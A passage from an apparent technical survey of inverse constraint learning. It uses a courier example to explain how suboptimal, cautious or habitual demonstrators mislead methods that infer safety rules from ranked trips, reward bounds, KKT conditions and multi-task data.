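Violations become useful evidence if someone marks them as bad. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort the demonstrations into groups ranked from most to least preferred. For the courier, the groups might be ring-road trips, square trips on quiet days and square trips on market days.

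As in MESC-IRL, each feature, such as being in a particular region, has an unknown penalty on top of the nominal reward. The model also has an on/off switch for each feature, which records whether the feature is a constraint at all. For a trajectory τᵢ from a better group and τⱼ from a worse one, the probability that a person prefers τᵢ is

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_i)-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_i)-m}+e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_j)}},$$

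where r̄ is the average reward per step after penalties and m is a margin that depends on the two groups. With m = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice.

The margin is included because the ordinary model records which of two trajectories is better but not by how much. With a penalty of 8, the square is worth 2 and the ring road 6, so at β = 1 the model gives the ring road a 98% chance of being preferred. A margin of 3 lowers that chance to 73%, and the penalty has to rise to 11 to bring it back to 98%. A larger margin between two groups therefore leads to a larger inferred penalty.

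The algorithm repeatedly switches a constraint on or off, or changes a penalty at random. It keeps every change that makes the rankings more probable, and some that make them less probable so that it can explore. Unlike methods that alternate between constraints and policies, it doesn't have to train a new policy for each candidate.

The method needs more from people than recorded trips:

- the group that each demonstration belongs to;
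- the order of the groups;
- the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, for example that one gap is four times as large as another.

Sorting demonstrations into groups is much less work than comparing every pair. With three groups of 60, 180 labels yield 10,800 comparisons. The person only has to recognize when a run has gone badly, and doesn't need to be able to write the rule down.

The relative gaps don't determine the overall size of the penalties. Suppose the courier's penalty is w₁ on quiet days and w₂ on market days. The gap between the ring road and a quiet-day crossing is w₁ − 4, and the gap between the two kinds of crossing is w₂ − w₁. If the second gap is four times the first, w₂ = 5w₁ − 16. Penalties of 5 and 9 fit this, and so do 10 and 34. Error-free rankings can't determine the overall size either, because spreading the groups further apart always makes such rankings more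 probable.

Papadimitriou and Brown tested the method in simulation. In one task, a point moved towards a goal past two regions with penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the method identified both regions and came close to the true penalties. A simpler Bayesian method without the switches inferred the wrong weights, including some on features that should have had none. The full method's estimates improved significantly when Papadimitriou and Brown set the margins so that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was four times the gap between the good and bad ones. They took that ratio from the true rewards, and the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the test doesn't show how accurately people can judge such gaps.

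Another experiment compared the ranking method with the budget method of Gaurav and colleagues, on a HalfCheetah with a wall at position 8 and an Ant with a wall at 10. The budget method received 200 demonstrations as good examples, although some of them broke the rule. The ranking method received 100 good and 100 bad ones. For HalfCheetah, the mean squared error in the wall's position was 69.74 with the budget method and 0.073 with the ranking method. For Ant, it was 103.37 and 0.20. The ranking method was also six to seven times faster.

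The comparison is less informative than it looks. An error of 69.74 means that the inferred wall was about 8.4 units from the true one, and Papadimitriou and Brown report that the budget method tended to put the wall near the starting point. Violations should push the inferred wall outwards, beyond the true one, so something else probably went wrong in training. The ranking method also had labels, so its better result shows the value of labels at least as much as that of the algorithm.

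### Recent methods

Some recent work still assumes demonstrators who never break the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, from January 2025, defines the task with safe expert trajectories, and so does the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, also assumes an expert who satisfies the constraint. It trains the constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learner visits from the states the expert visits, so the classifier would label the states of a violating expert as safe.

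The 2026 method by Li and colleagues relies on people's judgments instead of clean demonstrations. The drawback, as with ranked groups, is that someone has to look at the trajectories and recognize the violations.

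## Demonstrators who obey the rule but perform below the best

A courier who never enters the square can still choose a poor route. Suppose she takes the back lane every day for a reward of 4, although the ring road is allowed and worth 6. Her record contains no violations for a slip rate to explain, but it will still mislead an observer who assumes she chose the best allowed route.

### Why a better route looks forbidden

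Many methods rest on the inference that a trajectory which would have earned more than the demonstrated one must contain something forbidden. It needs four premises:

- she obeyed the rule;
- no allowed trajectory would have earned more than hers;
- the observer knows the reward she was pursuing;
- the observer knows which trajectories were physically possible.

For example, if the observer doesn't know about a toll on the ring road, the third premise fails, and drivers who avoid the road because of the toll seem to be obeying a ban.

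Even with all four premises, a better trajectory shows only that at least one of its steps is forbidden. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by changing the demonstration at only a few points. If changing a single point raises the reward, the new point must be forbidden. They prove that this method can reveal only the edge of a forbidden region. To identify one state as forbidden, the observer has to know that the others on the trajectory are safe, so the forbidden state lies within one step of a safe one.

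The inference can still narrow the possibilities a great deal. On a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations leave 256 of these sets if they are used only to show that the cells they visit are safe. Adding the inference from better trajectories leaves 3.

All of that extra power comes from assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. When the courier takes the back lane, the observer correctly concludes that the square is forbidden but wrongly concludes the same about the ring road. More back-lane trips don't help, because two hundred of them lead to the same conclusion as one. A single ring-road trip would correct the mistake, since a demonstrated route can't be forbidden. Chou and colleagues drop an inferred violation when a new demonstration contradicts it. They introduced this rule to handle errors from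 dividing space and time into cells, but it works equally well here.

### A bound on the shortfall

The observer can weaken the second premise instead of dropping it. Let τ_D be the demonstration and τ* the best allowed trajectory, and suppose that the demonstrator misses at most a fraction δ of the best allowed reward:

$$r(\tau_D) \ge (1-\delta)\,r(\tau^*).$$

No allowed trajectory earns more than τ*, so none earns more than r(τ_D)/(1 − δ). Anything above that threshold must break the rule. For the courier who always takes the back lane, the result depends on δ as follows:

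| δ | Threshold | Routes that must be forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | Square and ring road |
| 0.2 | 5 | Square and ring road |
| 0.4 | 6.67 | Square |
| 0.7 | 13.3 | None |

Once δ reaches 1/3, the share of the best allowed reward that she actually misses, the observer no longer infers that the ring road is forbidden. Above 0.6, the observer no longer infers that the square is forbidden either, and so learns nothing. Any value in between gives the right rule, but the width of that range depends on the square's reward. If that reward were 6.5 instead of 10, only values between 0.33 and 0.38 would work.

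The data can show that δ is too small but not that it is too large, because there could always be a better allowed route that the courier never tried. If she sometimes took the ring road, her other trips would be worth a third less than those, so δ would have to be at least 1/3. The bound also has to hold for every trip, so a single bad day can change the result. With δ at 0.4, one trip worth only 3 because of a flat tire lowers the threshold to 5, and the ring road is again suspected of being forbidden. A single δ shared by several people of unequal skill has the same weakness.

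The two kinds of error aren't equally serious. If δ is too small, a robot courier avoids the ring road and loses 2 points per trip, but if δ is too large, it drives through the square. An observer who cares mostly about safety therefore has a reason to choose a small δ, even for a demonstrator who isn't very good.

Chou and colleagues minimize a cost, such as travel time, and define δ as the largest fraction by which the demonstration's cost can exceed the lowest allowed cost. If the demonstration costs c, anything with a cost below c/(1 + δ) must be forbidden. With δ = 0.25 and a demonstrated drive of 10 km, a route shorter than 8 km must break a rule, while one between 8 and 10 km may be a legal route that the driver missed.

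Chou and colleagues give two ways to treat the uncertain trajectories. The simpler is to discard them, which avoids wrongly marking cells as forbidden but may leave little to learn from if δ is large. The other is to give each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. The observer then solves for a map that assigns every cell a probability of being forbidden. Demonstrated cells get zero, and the probabilities along an uncertain trajectory must add up to at least that trajectory's own probability. Among the maps that meet these conditions, they choose a smooth one, in which neighboring cells have similar values.

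They tested this on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory that cost less than 90% as much as the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and decreased the probability linearly to zero at 100%. The recovered map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels would be wrong. The 90% threshold and the linear decrease were assumptions about the drivers, not measurements.

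For the courier, the same straight line with δ = 0.4 would rise from a probability of 0 at a reward of 4 to 1 at a reward of 6.67. The ring road, with a reward of 6, would get a 75% probability of being forbidden although it is legal. Someone who then banned everything above 50% would get the same answer as with δ = 0. Weighting uses more trajectories than discarding, but its accuracy depends on the guess about how people fall short of the best.

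### Positive-unlabeled constraint learning

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, combine the bound with a neural network, so that the observer doesn't need to know the shape of the forbidden region. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from examples of one class and a mixed pile without labels. Here the demonstrated states are the positive examples, since the demonstrator obeys the rule. The pile consists of states that the learner's own policy visits, some allowed and some forbidden. Each round has four steps:

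1. The learner improves its policy under the current constraint and runs it from the starting point of each demonstration.
2. A filter keeps a run τ only if (1 − δ)r(τ) is at least the reward of the matching demonstration.
3. Within the surviving runs, a distance test picks out the states that are unlike anything demonstrated. It averages the distance to the k nearest demonstrated states and marks a state as reliably forbidden if this exceeds a threshold d_r.
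4. A network learns to separate the demonstrated states from the reliably forbidden ones, including those from earlier rounds.

Under the distance test, places that both good and bad runs visit stay allowed. When the learner drives through the square, for example, its trip starts on the same street as every other trip, so that street stays allowed.

However, the distance test can wrongly mark a whole route as forbidden if the courier never takes it. With δ = 0, the learner's ring-road trip passes the filter, and the test marks the ring road as forbidden because it is far from the back lane. With δ = 0.4, the ring-road trip scores 3.6, below her 4, so the filter removes it. The trip through the square scores 6 and stays in. The test then marks the square as forbidden, along with any legal street leading into it that is far enough from the back lane.

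This kind of overreach appeared in Peng and Billard's experiments. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without hitting tall cylinders, and the learner was given ten demonstrations. Averaged over 15 runs, the learned constraint covered 94.2% of the forbidden space, but only 47.6% of what it marked was actually forbidden, so the marked region was about twice the size of the true one. The resulting policy broke the true rule on 0.47% of steps. A faster method of computing the policy, which bends a straight path around the learned obstacles, reduced this to 0.15% with slightly more overreach.

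In a second task, the arm had to respect hidden speed limits, which were lower than its physical limits in two of the three directions. Peng and Billard measured accuracy as the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, divided by their union. Over 8 runs with 30 demonstrations, their method scored 0.87, against 0.77 for MECL, the neural maximum-entropy method. Its policies broke the limits on 3.47% of steps, against 28.1% for MECL. On HalfCheetah, where the network had to find a wall using 18 state variables, their method had the highest overlap of the four methods compared and the second-lowest violation rate.

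These results are weak evidence about the effect of δ. Peng and Billard generated the reaching demonstrations with a deliberately suboptimal agent, yet they set δ to 0 in the two-dimensional version of the task and 0.03 in the three-dimensional one. They studied how performance changed with d_r, on which it depended fairly strongly, but not with δ. The method probably succeeded at δ = 0 because the agent was close to optimal, or because the distance test compensated for small shortfalls by ignoring states near the demonstrations.

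A fraction of the best reward also makes sense only if rewards are positive and their zero point is meaningful. Adding 10 to every route's reward would not change the courier's choices, but it would cut her shortfall from 33% to 12.5%. In the reaching tasks, the reward is minus the path length. Taken literally, the filter with δ = 0.03 then keeps runs up to 3% *longer* than the demonstration, when it should keep only shorter ones. The cost version of the bound in Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper doesn't have this problem.

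### Testing only small improvements

Another group of methods tests only whether the demonstrator could have done better by changing her behavior slightly, and ignores entirely different routes. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which normally hold at any solution to a smooth constrained problem, even one that is only the best among its near neighbors.

The courier's speed on an empty road is an easy example, because it can vary continuously. Suppose her reward r(v) rises with speed v up to 70 km/h, after which fuel costs outweigh the time saved, and that there is an unknown speed limit L. The KKT conditions are

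$$r'(v)=\lambda,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,(v-L)=0,\qquad v\le L.$$

The first condition, stationarity, requires a multiplier λ to balance any remaining gain from going faster. The third, complementary slackness, allows λ to be positive only if she is driving exactly at the limit. At 50 km/h she would still gain from speeding up, so λ is positive and the limit must be 50. At 70 km/h she would gain nothing from speeding up, so λ is zero and the limit could be 70 or higher.

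Suppose she drives at 47, 48 and 50 km/h on different days. No value of L satisfies the conditions for all three. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) handles such cases by keeping the limit v ≤ L and the sign of λ as strict requirements and minimizing the total error in the other two conditions. For the three trips, the best L is 50, her fastest recorded speed. A higher L would make the 50 km/h trip fit worse and the others no better.

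This version tolerates sloppiness without a δ, as long as the demonstrator sometimes comes close to the limit. If the true limit were 60 and she never went above 50, the inferred limit would still be 50. Whether her slowness reflects a rule at all is a separate problem.

Switching from the back lane to the ring road isn't a small change, so a courier who always takes the back lane can satisfy the KKT conditions without any rule. A KKT method therefore doesn't infer a false ban on the ring road, but it also misses the real ban on the square. Chou and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that assuming local optimality never reveals more forbidden states than assuming global optimality, if the observer can check every better trajectory. In practice nobody can, and on a simulated quadrotor with 23 unknown constraint parameters, the KKT method learned more than a method that samples better trajectories.

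When the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and the form of the constraint is known, the method never wrongly certifies a state as forbidden or safe. Chou and colleagues could not extend this guarantee to suboptimal demonstrations, because there is no general relation between how much reward a demonstration loses and how badly it violates the KKT conditions.

Chou and colleagues tested their methods on five human demonstrations in virtual reality, which showed a seven-jointed robot arm how to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the bar or crowding the customer. The demonstrators were supposed to keep the arm's path short, and they did so imperfectly. The KKT method still recovered the safe and unsafe regions completely, by finding 15 numbers that describe boxes and angle limits. The sampling method lost some accuracy because a few of the shorter trajectories were in fact safe,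 which is the back-lane error again. It also missed the bar top and the cabinet, which Chou and colleagues attribute to too few samples.

### The Fetch-Reach test

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) uses the same KKT conditions to infer linear constraints, but avoids the slow integer programming of the earlier method. When the constraints are fixed, finding the multipliers is a least-squares problem with simple bounds, and so is finding the constraints when the multipliers are fixed. The algorithm alternates between these two problems. It adds constraints one at a time and stops when another constraint no longer reduces the error in the KKT conditions by much.

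Papadimitriou and Li tested suboptimal demonstrations on Fetch-Reach, a simulated robot arm whose gripper had to follow a target path for eight steps. The gripper's horizontal coordinates had to satisfy x ≥ 0.9 and y ≤ 1.1, but the target path went beyond both limits, so the gripper could not follow it exactly without violating them. They first computed optimal trajectories for a simplified robot that moves exactly as commanded, then used a feedback controller to make the simulated arm follow them. The arm came close to the planned points but did not reach them exactly, so its recorded path was no longer optimal under the simplified model.

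They inferred the limits from both kinds of trajectory, with one demonstration or ten, and averaged the results over 10 simulations. As expected, the KKT error was larger for the paths the arm actually took. They measured how much of the allowed and forbidden regions fell within the inferred limits, and concluded that the method still worked, even with a single demonstration.

The test supports only a narrow claim, because the arm's errors were small deviations from a good plan, like those of a courier who drives at 48 or 49 when she means to drive at 50. Papadimitriou and Li didn't test a demonstrator with a bad plan. They did find that small errors can matter when data are scarce. In a separate two-dimensional task with noise added to the recorded positions, one of the two limits inferred from a single demonstration was sometimes in the wrong place, while the limits inferred from ten demonstrations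 were more accurate.

### Detours and optimality conditions together

The October 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses both kinds of evidence to train one neural constraint. One part of the training objective penalizes errors in the KKT conditions along the demonstrations. The other uses the simulated detours described earlier, each made by randomly changing 24 consecutive demonstrated actions. It keeps the detours whose predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, is higher than that of the demonstrated actions, and trains the network to score each one as forbidden on average.

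The method assumes optimal, rule-abiding demonstrators and a known reward with a known gradient. It has no δ, so a detour counts as evidence however small its advantage is. Zhang and colleagues checked the inference against the true rules of five simulated robot tasks, which the learner never saw. Between 92% and 100% of the detours the method kept contained a violation, so inferring that a better detour was forbidden was nearly always correct for demonstrators trained to be good at the task. They report no such check for less skilled demonstrators.

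They also trained the network with each kind of evidence alone. For a dataset from imperfect policies, the table compares the share of steps that each learned constraint allowed with the share that the true rule allows. In the "detours" column, the learner also knew that the demonstrated states were safe.

| Task and limited quantity | True rule | Detours | KKT conditions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
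| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 2% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 15% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 9% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 1% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 4% | 69% | 20% |

Inference from detours alone banned almost everything the demonstrators hadn't done. Inference from the KKT conditions alone was too lenient on four of the five tasks, since those conditions give little information about places far from the demonstrations. Using both produced constraints much closer to the true ones, though still too strict on every task.

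Across the five tasks, the combined method averaged 35% to 97% fewer steps that broke the true rules than ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from a fixed dataset and also needs examples of imperfect behavior. Results varied a lot between runs. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. The maze demonstrators followed shortest paths on a grid with a simple controller, which is not exactly the best behavior for the reward, so the method tolerates at least that much imperfection.

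An error in the reward can cause similar problems to a demonstrator's error. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict its values, the HalfCheetah policy broke the rule on 134 of 1,000 steps, up from 54. Training the network to match the reward's gradient as well as its values reduced this to 51. The KKT conditions depend on the gradient, which can be wrong even when the predicted values are nearly right.

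In the simpler test described earlier, where only the wall's position was unknown, the KKT method placed BlockedAnt's wall at −2.05 instead of −3. Its formulation rules out any wall that the demonstration crossed. If the solver enforced this exactly, the single demonstration stayed at least 0.95 units from the true wall, and the method inferred too strict a limit, as it would from a driver who never goes above 50 where the limit is 60. ICSDICE, given the same form of rule, erred by about as much in the other direction and placed the wall at −3.99.

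## Caution, habit or limited ability mistaken for a rule

A bound on the courier's shortfall helps only if someone can estimate how far her trips fall below the best. Without a bound, an observer who can choose any cost function can explain any trips, however poor, as the best the rules allow.

### A constraint that copies the reward

Let J(π_E, r) be the demonstrator's own expected reward, as before, and set the cost of each step to

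$$c(s,a) = \frac{d\; r(s,a)}{J(\pi_E, r)}.$$

The expected cost of any policy π is then d times J(π, r)/J(π_E, r), which stays within the budget d exactly when π earns no more reward than the demonstrator. Since the constraint rules out only policies that earn more than hers, her policy is optimal under it.

The courier who takes the back lane every day earns 4. With a budget of 1, the copied costs are 2.5 for the square, 1.5 for the ring road and 1 for the back lane. Any mixture that includes one of the better routes goes over budget, so the back lane is the best she can do.

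The convergence proof in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* uses the same cost function to show that the constraint step can always push the policies found so far over budget if they earn more than the demonstrator's. The proof doesn't require a good demonstrator, so the theorem covers a lazy courier as well as a perfect one, provided its three assumptions hold. It therefore guarantees imitation of the demonstrator, not recovery of the true rule. Gaurav and colleagues' suspicion that suboptimal data would lead to some substitute constraint is well founded, since at least one substitute always exists.

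Copying the reward as a cost requires a non-negative reward, because a negative reward would give a negative cost. The class of cost functions must also contain a scaled version of the reward. A network with outputs capped at 1 can't produce a cost of 2.5, but with a budget of 0.4 the copied costs are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which are within the cap. In longer tasks the cap hardly matters, because each step contributes only a small part of the total. If each of 200 steps earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is about 87, and a budget of 50 gives a copied cost of 0.58 per step.

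The budget method can go wrong without finding this particular function. On the back-lane trips, with a budget of 0.25, costs capped at 1 and only the costs that matter changing in each round, the learner first takes the square every day, so the square's cost rises to 1. It then mixes the square with the ring road, and the ring road's cost rises to 1 too. Next it mixes the square with the back lane, whose cost rises to 0.25, the most that the courier's own trips permit. Only the back lane now fits the budget, so the learner matches the courier's trips exactly, but it has ruled out the ring road, which is legal.

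The copied constraint behaves even more strangely if the back lane closes and a robot courier may stay at the depot for no reward and no cost. The constraint then lets it take the ring road on two days in three, or the square on two days in five, and it earns 4 on average either way. The constraint only limits the robot's average earnings to the old courier's, without keeping it out of the square or letting it take the ring road every day.

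One could look for learned costs that merely copy the reward by checking whether the cost rises with the reward, but the cost of a genuine rule can do so too. For example, if an agent earns reward for moving forward and must obey a speed limit, the true constraint cost is close to a copy of the reward.

### Caution and limits that nobody reaches

Conservatism means staying further from the limit than the constraint requires. It is easy to confuse with a limit that simply doesn't matter for the task. Return to the courier on an empty road, whose reward rises with speed up to 70 km/h. An observer who assumes that she is optimal draws these conclusions:

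| True limit | Margin she keeps | Her speed | Inferred limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0 | 70 | 70 or higher |
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the true limit is 90, the observer learns little but makes no mistake. But the cautious driver's data look the same as those of a driver who goes right up to a limit of 50.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2020) handles the harmless case well. The method keeps the whole set of constraints consistent with the optimality conditions of the demonstrations, and uses that set to build a belief about which constraint is true. The set contains every limit from 70 up for the driver at 70, but only 50 for the cautious driver at 50. The reported uncertainty is therefore smallest where caution has misled the observer.

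Demonstrations of better-chosen tasks have the same weakness. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that demonstrations recorded for other purposes may reveal little about the constraint. Its algorithm repeatedly picks start and goal states for which a demonstration should reduce the uncertainty, and it needs no examples of violations. Giving the courier an urgent parcel, so that driving above 70 is worthwhile, would help to locate the limit of 90, but a driver who always stays 10 km/h below the limit would still not go above 80.

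The same doubt applies to the highway data from earlier. The learned gaps of 3 to 4 seconds could reflect the gap drivers think they must keep, or one they find comfortable even though a much shorter one would be allowed.

### Habit

Suppose the courier learned the back lane in her first week and has never tried anything else. The maximum-entropy model treats each day's route as an independent choice. At β = 1 with the square forbidden, it gives the back lane a probability of 0.119, so forbidding the ring road as well makes each trip 8.4 times as probable. After twenty trips, the likelihood ratio in favor of the false ban on the ring road is about 3 × 10¹⁸.

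If she made one decision and repeated it, the twenty trips provide about as much evidence as one. An observer who initially thought a ring-road ban twenty times less likely than no ban would then put its probability at 30%, instead of being almost certain of it. More trips to the same address would make an observer more confident of a ban only if they treated each trip as a separate decision.

### Limited ability or equipment

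A courier on a cargo bicycle may avoid the ring road because she can't keep up with the traffic. Her choice is optimal for her, so neither a slip rate nor a bound on her shortfall describes it well. The restriction is real, but it comes from the bicycle, so a robot van shouldn't adopt it.

In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study demonstrators who are competent but can use only some of the robot's actions, for example because a joystick moves one axis at a time. Methods for noisy demonstrators usually rank the recorded trajectories or filter out the errors, assuming that the data contain some near-optimal behavior. Here the robot's best behavior may be something the person could not have demonstrated.

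Their algorithm learns a reward for progress towards the goal. It ignores the recorded actions and works as follows:

1. A network learns to score each demonstrated state by how soon the demonstrator reached the goal from it. With a decay factor of 0.95, a state ten steps from the goal scores 0.60.
2. The robot explores with its full set of actions and earns reward whenever this score rises.
3. On the robot's own path, the algorithm finds stretches that begin and end in states where the network is confident, and fills in the scores between them.

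The last step matters because the usual training gives unfamiliar states a score near zero, which discourages shortcuts.

In a small grid world, the single demonstration used only the four compass directions and took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, and its episodes averaged 25.2 steps, where the shortest path was 24. None of the rival methods beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration range, the demonstrations averaged 264 steps and the learned policy about 103. An older method that also learns progress, but doesn't fill in the gaps, needed 113, so most of the gain came from ignoring the demonstrator's actions. On a real robot arm, the learned policy picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds.

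Li and colleagues do not infer constraints, and their tasks contain no hidden rule that the demonstrator was obeying. The results show how much a robot loses by inheriting a person's limitations. They do not test whether the algorithm would comply with a real prohibition, and it has no means of doing so. Given the courier's trips, it would learn that the address is the goal and reward the robot for driving through the square. Constraint inference instead assumes that every shortcut the courier passed up was forbidden.

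An observer who knows about the bicycle can include it in the model of what she could do. The ring road then drops out of the sum Z(C), and a ban on the square alone explains her trips perfectly. The observer can't tell whether the ring road is also banned. This approach requires knowing about the bicycle, whereas Li and colleagues allow for demonstrators whose restrictions nobody has recorded.

### Preferring the least restrictive constraint

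The observer usually chooses the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. This removes spurious rules, except those needed to make a poor demonstrator look optimal.

The demonstrator is optimal only if every policy that earns more than hers is forbidden. The copied cost forbids exactly those policies. Measured by which policies it rules out, it is therefore the least restrictive constraint that makes her optimal, so the preference for the least restrictive constraint selects it.

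In the probabilistic version, the result depends on the stopping threshold. In Scobee and Sastry's procedure, with β = 1 and only back-lane trips, forbidding the square reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 3.89, and then forbidding the ring road reduces it by another 2.13. With a threshold of 3, the procedure would forbid only the square, whereas their threshold of 0.1 would lead it to forbid both. But the higher threshold would also miss a real ban on the ring road, because a courier obeying that ban would produce the same trips.

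### Restricting the cost class

A narrower set of candidate rules can exclude the false rule that matches the courier's behaviour. If the only candidates are bans on types of street, and "main roads" isn't among them, no candidate explains why the courier avoids the ring road. The poor fit is at least a sign to the observer that something other than a rule is affecting the route.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested narrow classes of constraint on a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. In one task its speed could not exceed 0.75, and in the other it had to stay on one side of a sloping line. They restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed in the first task and of position in the second. After ten rounds the constraint error had fallen from 0.249 to 0.006 for speed and from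 0.052 to zero for position, and the learned policies earned more reward than the demonstrators.

The narrow class wasn't enough on its own. Kim and colleagues tested the same classes with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method, which estimated the constraint once from policies that outperformed the demonstrator. Its errors stayed at 0.246 and 0.311, and its policies broke both rules much more.

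These demonstrators had been trained under the true rules. In another test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policies still earned more than the noisy demonstrators and were as safe. Random noise is a poor model of caution, however. If a robot never exceeded 0.5 out of caution, its behavior would fit a linear speed limit of 0.5 just as well as the real robot's behavior fitted a limit of 0.75. Restricting the class of constraints rules out only the wrong constraints that the class can't express, and it can still express a limit with the right form and the wrong value.

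### Requiring one constraint to fit several tasks

A cost that copies one task's reward is unlikely to fit a task with a different reward. Suppose the courier also delivers to a second address, where the reward is 3 for the square, 9 for the ring road and 2 for the back lane, and she takes the ring road. The copied cost of the ring road is 1.5, above the budget of 1, so the observer can reject the copied costs. Any constraint that fits her choices at both addresses has to allow the ring road, and a robot courier can then use it for the first address and earn 6 instead of 4.

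In 2018, Chou and colleagues framed the problem as finding a constraint shared across tasks. Kim and colleagues solve it by extending the formulation that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified. Each task has its own learner, and an opposing player picks one constraint for all the tasks. From the constraints that every demonstrator satisfies, it picks the one that makes the demonstrators look as good as possible compared with the learners. In the single-task version, a learner that explores at random reaches every accessible state, so the opposing player gains by forbidding everywhere the demonstrator didn't go. Demonstrations of other tasks cover more of those places, which the player then can't forbid.

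Their guarantee doesn't require an optimal demonstrator either. After enough rounds, the learner is about as safe as the demonstrator under the true constraint and earns at least as much reward. This is a weaker guarantee than finding the rule, since on a single task, a robot that takes the back lane every day would meet it.

The main experiment used a simulated maze with ten goals, each with two starting points. The robot could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. A network trained on one goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and then averaging their outputs, or taking the strictest, didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. Across the ten tasks, the learned policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round, although the learner never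 interacted with the real walls.

In theory, identifying the constraint uniquely takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues need as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, which would be 392 for a 7-by-7 grid with eight moves. Each demonstrator must also reach the limit, so cautious ones don't qualify. They call unique identification too strong a goal and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. By the inequality in their proof, scoring a thousand candidate constraints to within a fifth of the run length, with 95% confidence, takes about 530 tasks. That is a worst-case figure, and ten tasks were enough in the maze.

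The maze demonstrators followed a planner that knew the walls, so the experiment shows that demonstrating several tasks makes up for poor coverage. Whether it also makes up for a poor demonstrator depends on her flaw. If she avoids the ring road only when driving to one address, the false rule against it disappears once she takes it to another. If she takes the back lane to every address, rides the same bicycle on every job or always drives 10 km/h below the limit, several tasks do not help, because a false rule fits them all.

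### When the lenient answer is unsafe

The remedies so far loosen the constraint, which is dangerous when the demonstrator wasn't being cautious. Adding 10 km/h to the inferred limit in the table of speeds corrects it for the cautious driver but makes it too high for the driver whose limit really was 50.

The least restrictive constraint can fail even with a perfect demonstrator. Suppose a courier obeys a hard ban on the square and uses the ring road, earning 6. The copied costs, with a budget of 1, are 1.67 for the square, 1 for the ring road and 0.67 for the back lane. Under them, a robot courier may drive through the square one day in three if it takes the back lane on the other two. This earns 6 on average, the same as taking the ring road every day. If the ring road's value drops to 5, the mixture earns more, and the robot starts driving through the banned square.

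Chou and colleagues guarantee that, if the demonstrations are optimal, every state their 2018 method certifies as unsafe is in fact unsafe. That guarantee is useful for learning what a rule covers, but a robot that avoids only those states may still enter other forbidden ones. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that average over a distribution of possible constraints, because the average may be less strict than the true constraint. Their own method loosens the constraint as demonstrations accumulate, but more trips by the back lanes would not show that the ring road is safe.

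Tests with human demonstrators show errors in both directions. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks, all without violations. They compared a learner that ignored the constraints, VICRL, and their own algorithm, SafeQIL. In states unlike the demonstrated ones, SafeQIL discourages the learner from expecting more future reward than a demonstrated state offers. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost:

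| Task | Human | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 21.9, 63 | 5.3, 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 26.3, 5 | 27.1, 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −14.1, 35 | −3.8, 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −9.1, 56 | −0.6, 57 |

VICRL came close to human performance on the circle task. On the goal task it was too lenient and had a higher cost than the unconstrained learner. On the last two tasks its reward collapsed, and it still violated the constraints. SafeQIL always had a lower cost than the unconstrained learner, but on the goal task it got less than half the human reward and was still less safe than the humans.

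The people earned less than the unconstrained learner on three tasks and five times as much on the fourth. Obeying the rules accounts for some of the shortfall, and slow or cautious driving may account for the rest. Papadopoulos and Vouros don't report what the best rule-abiding policy would earn, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. They also don't repeat the comparison with trained demonstrators, which would show how much of VICRL's difficulty came from using human data.

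## Datasets from demonstrators of unequal skill

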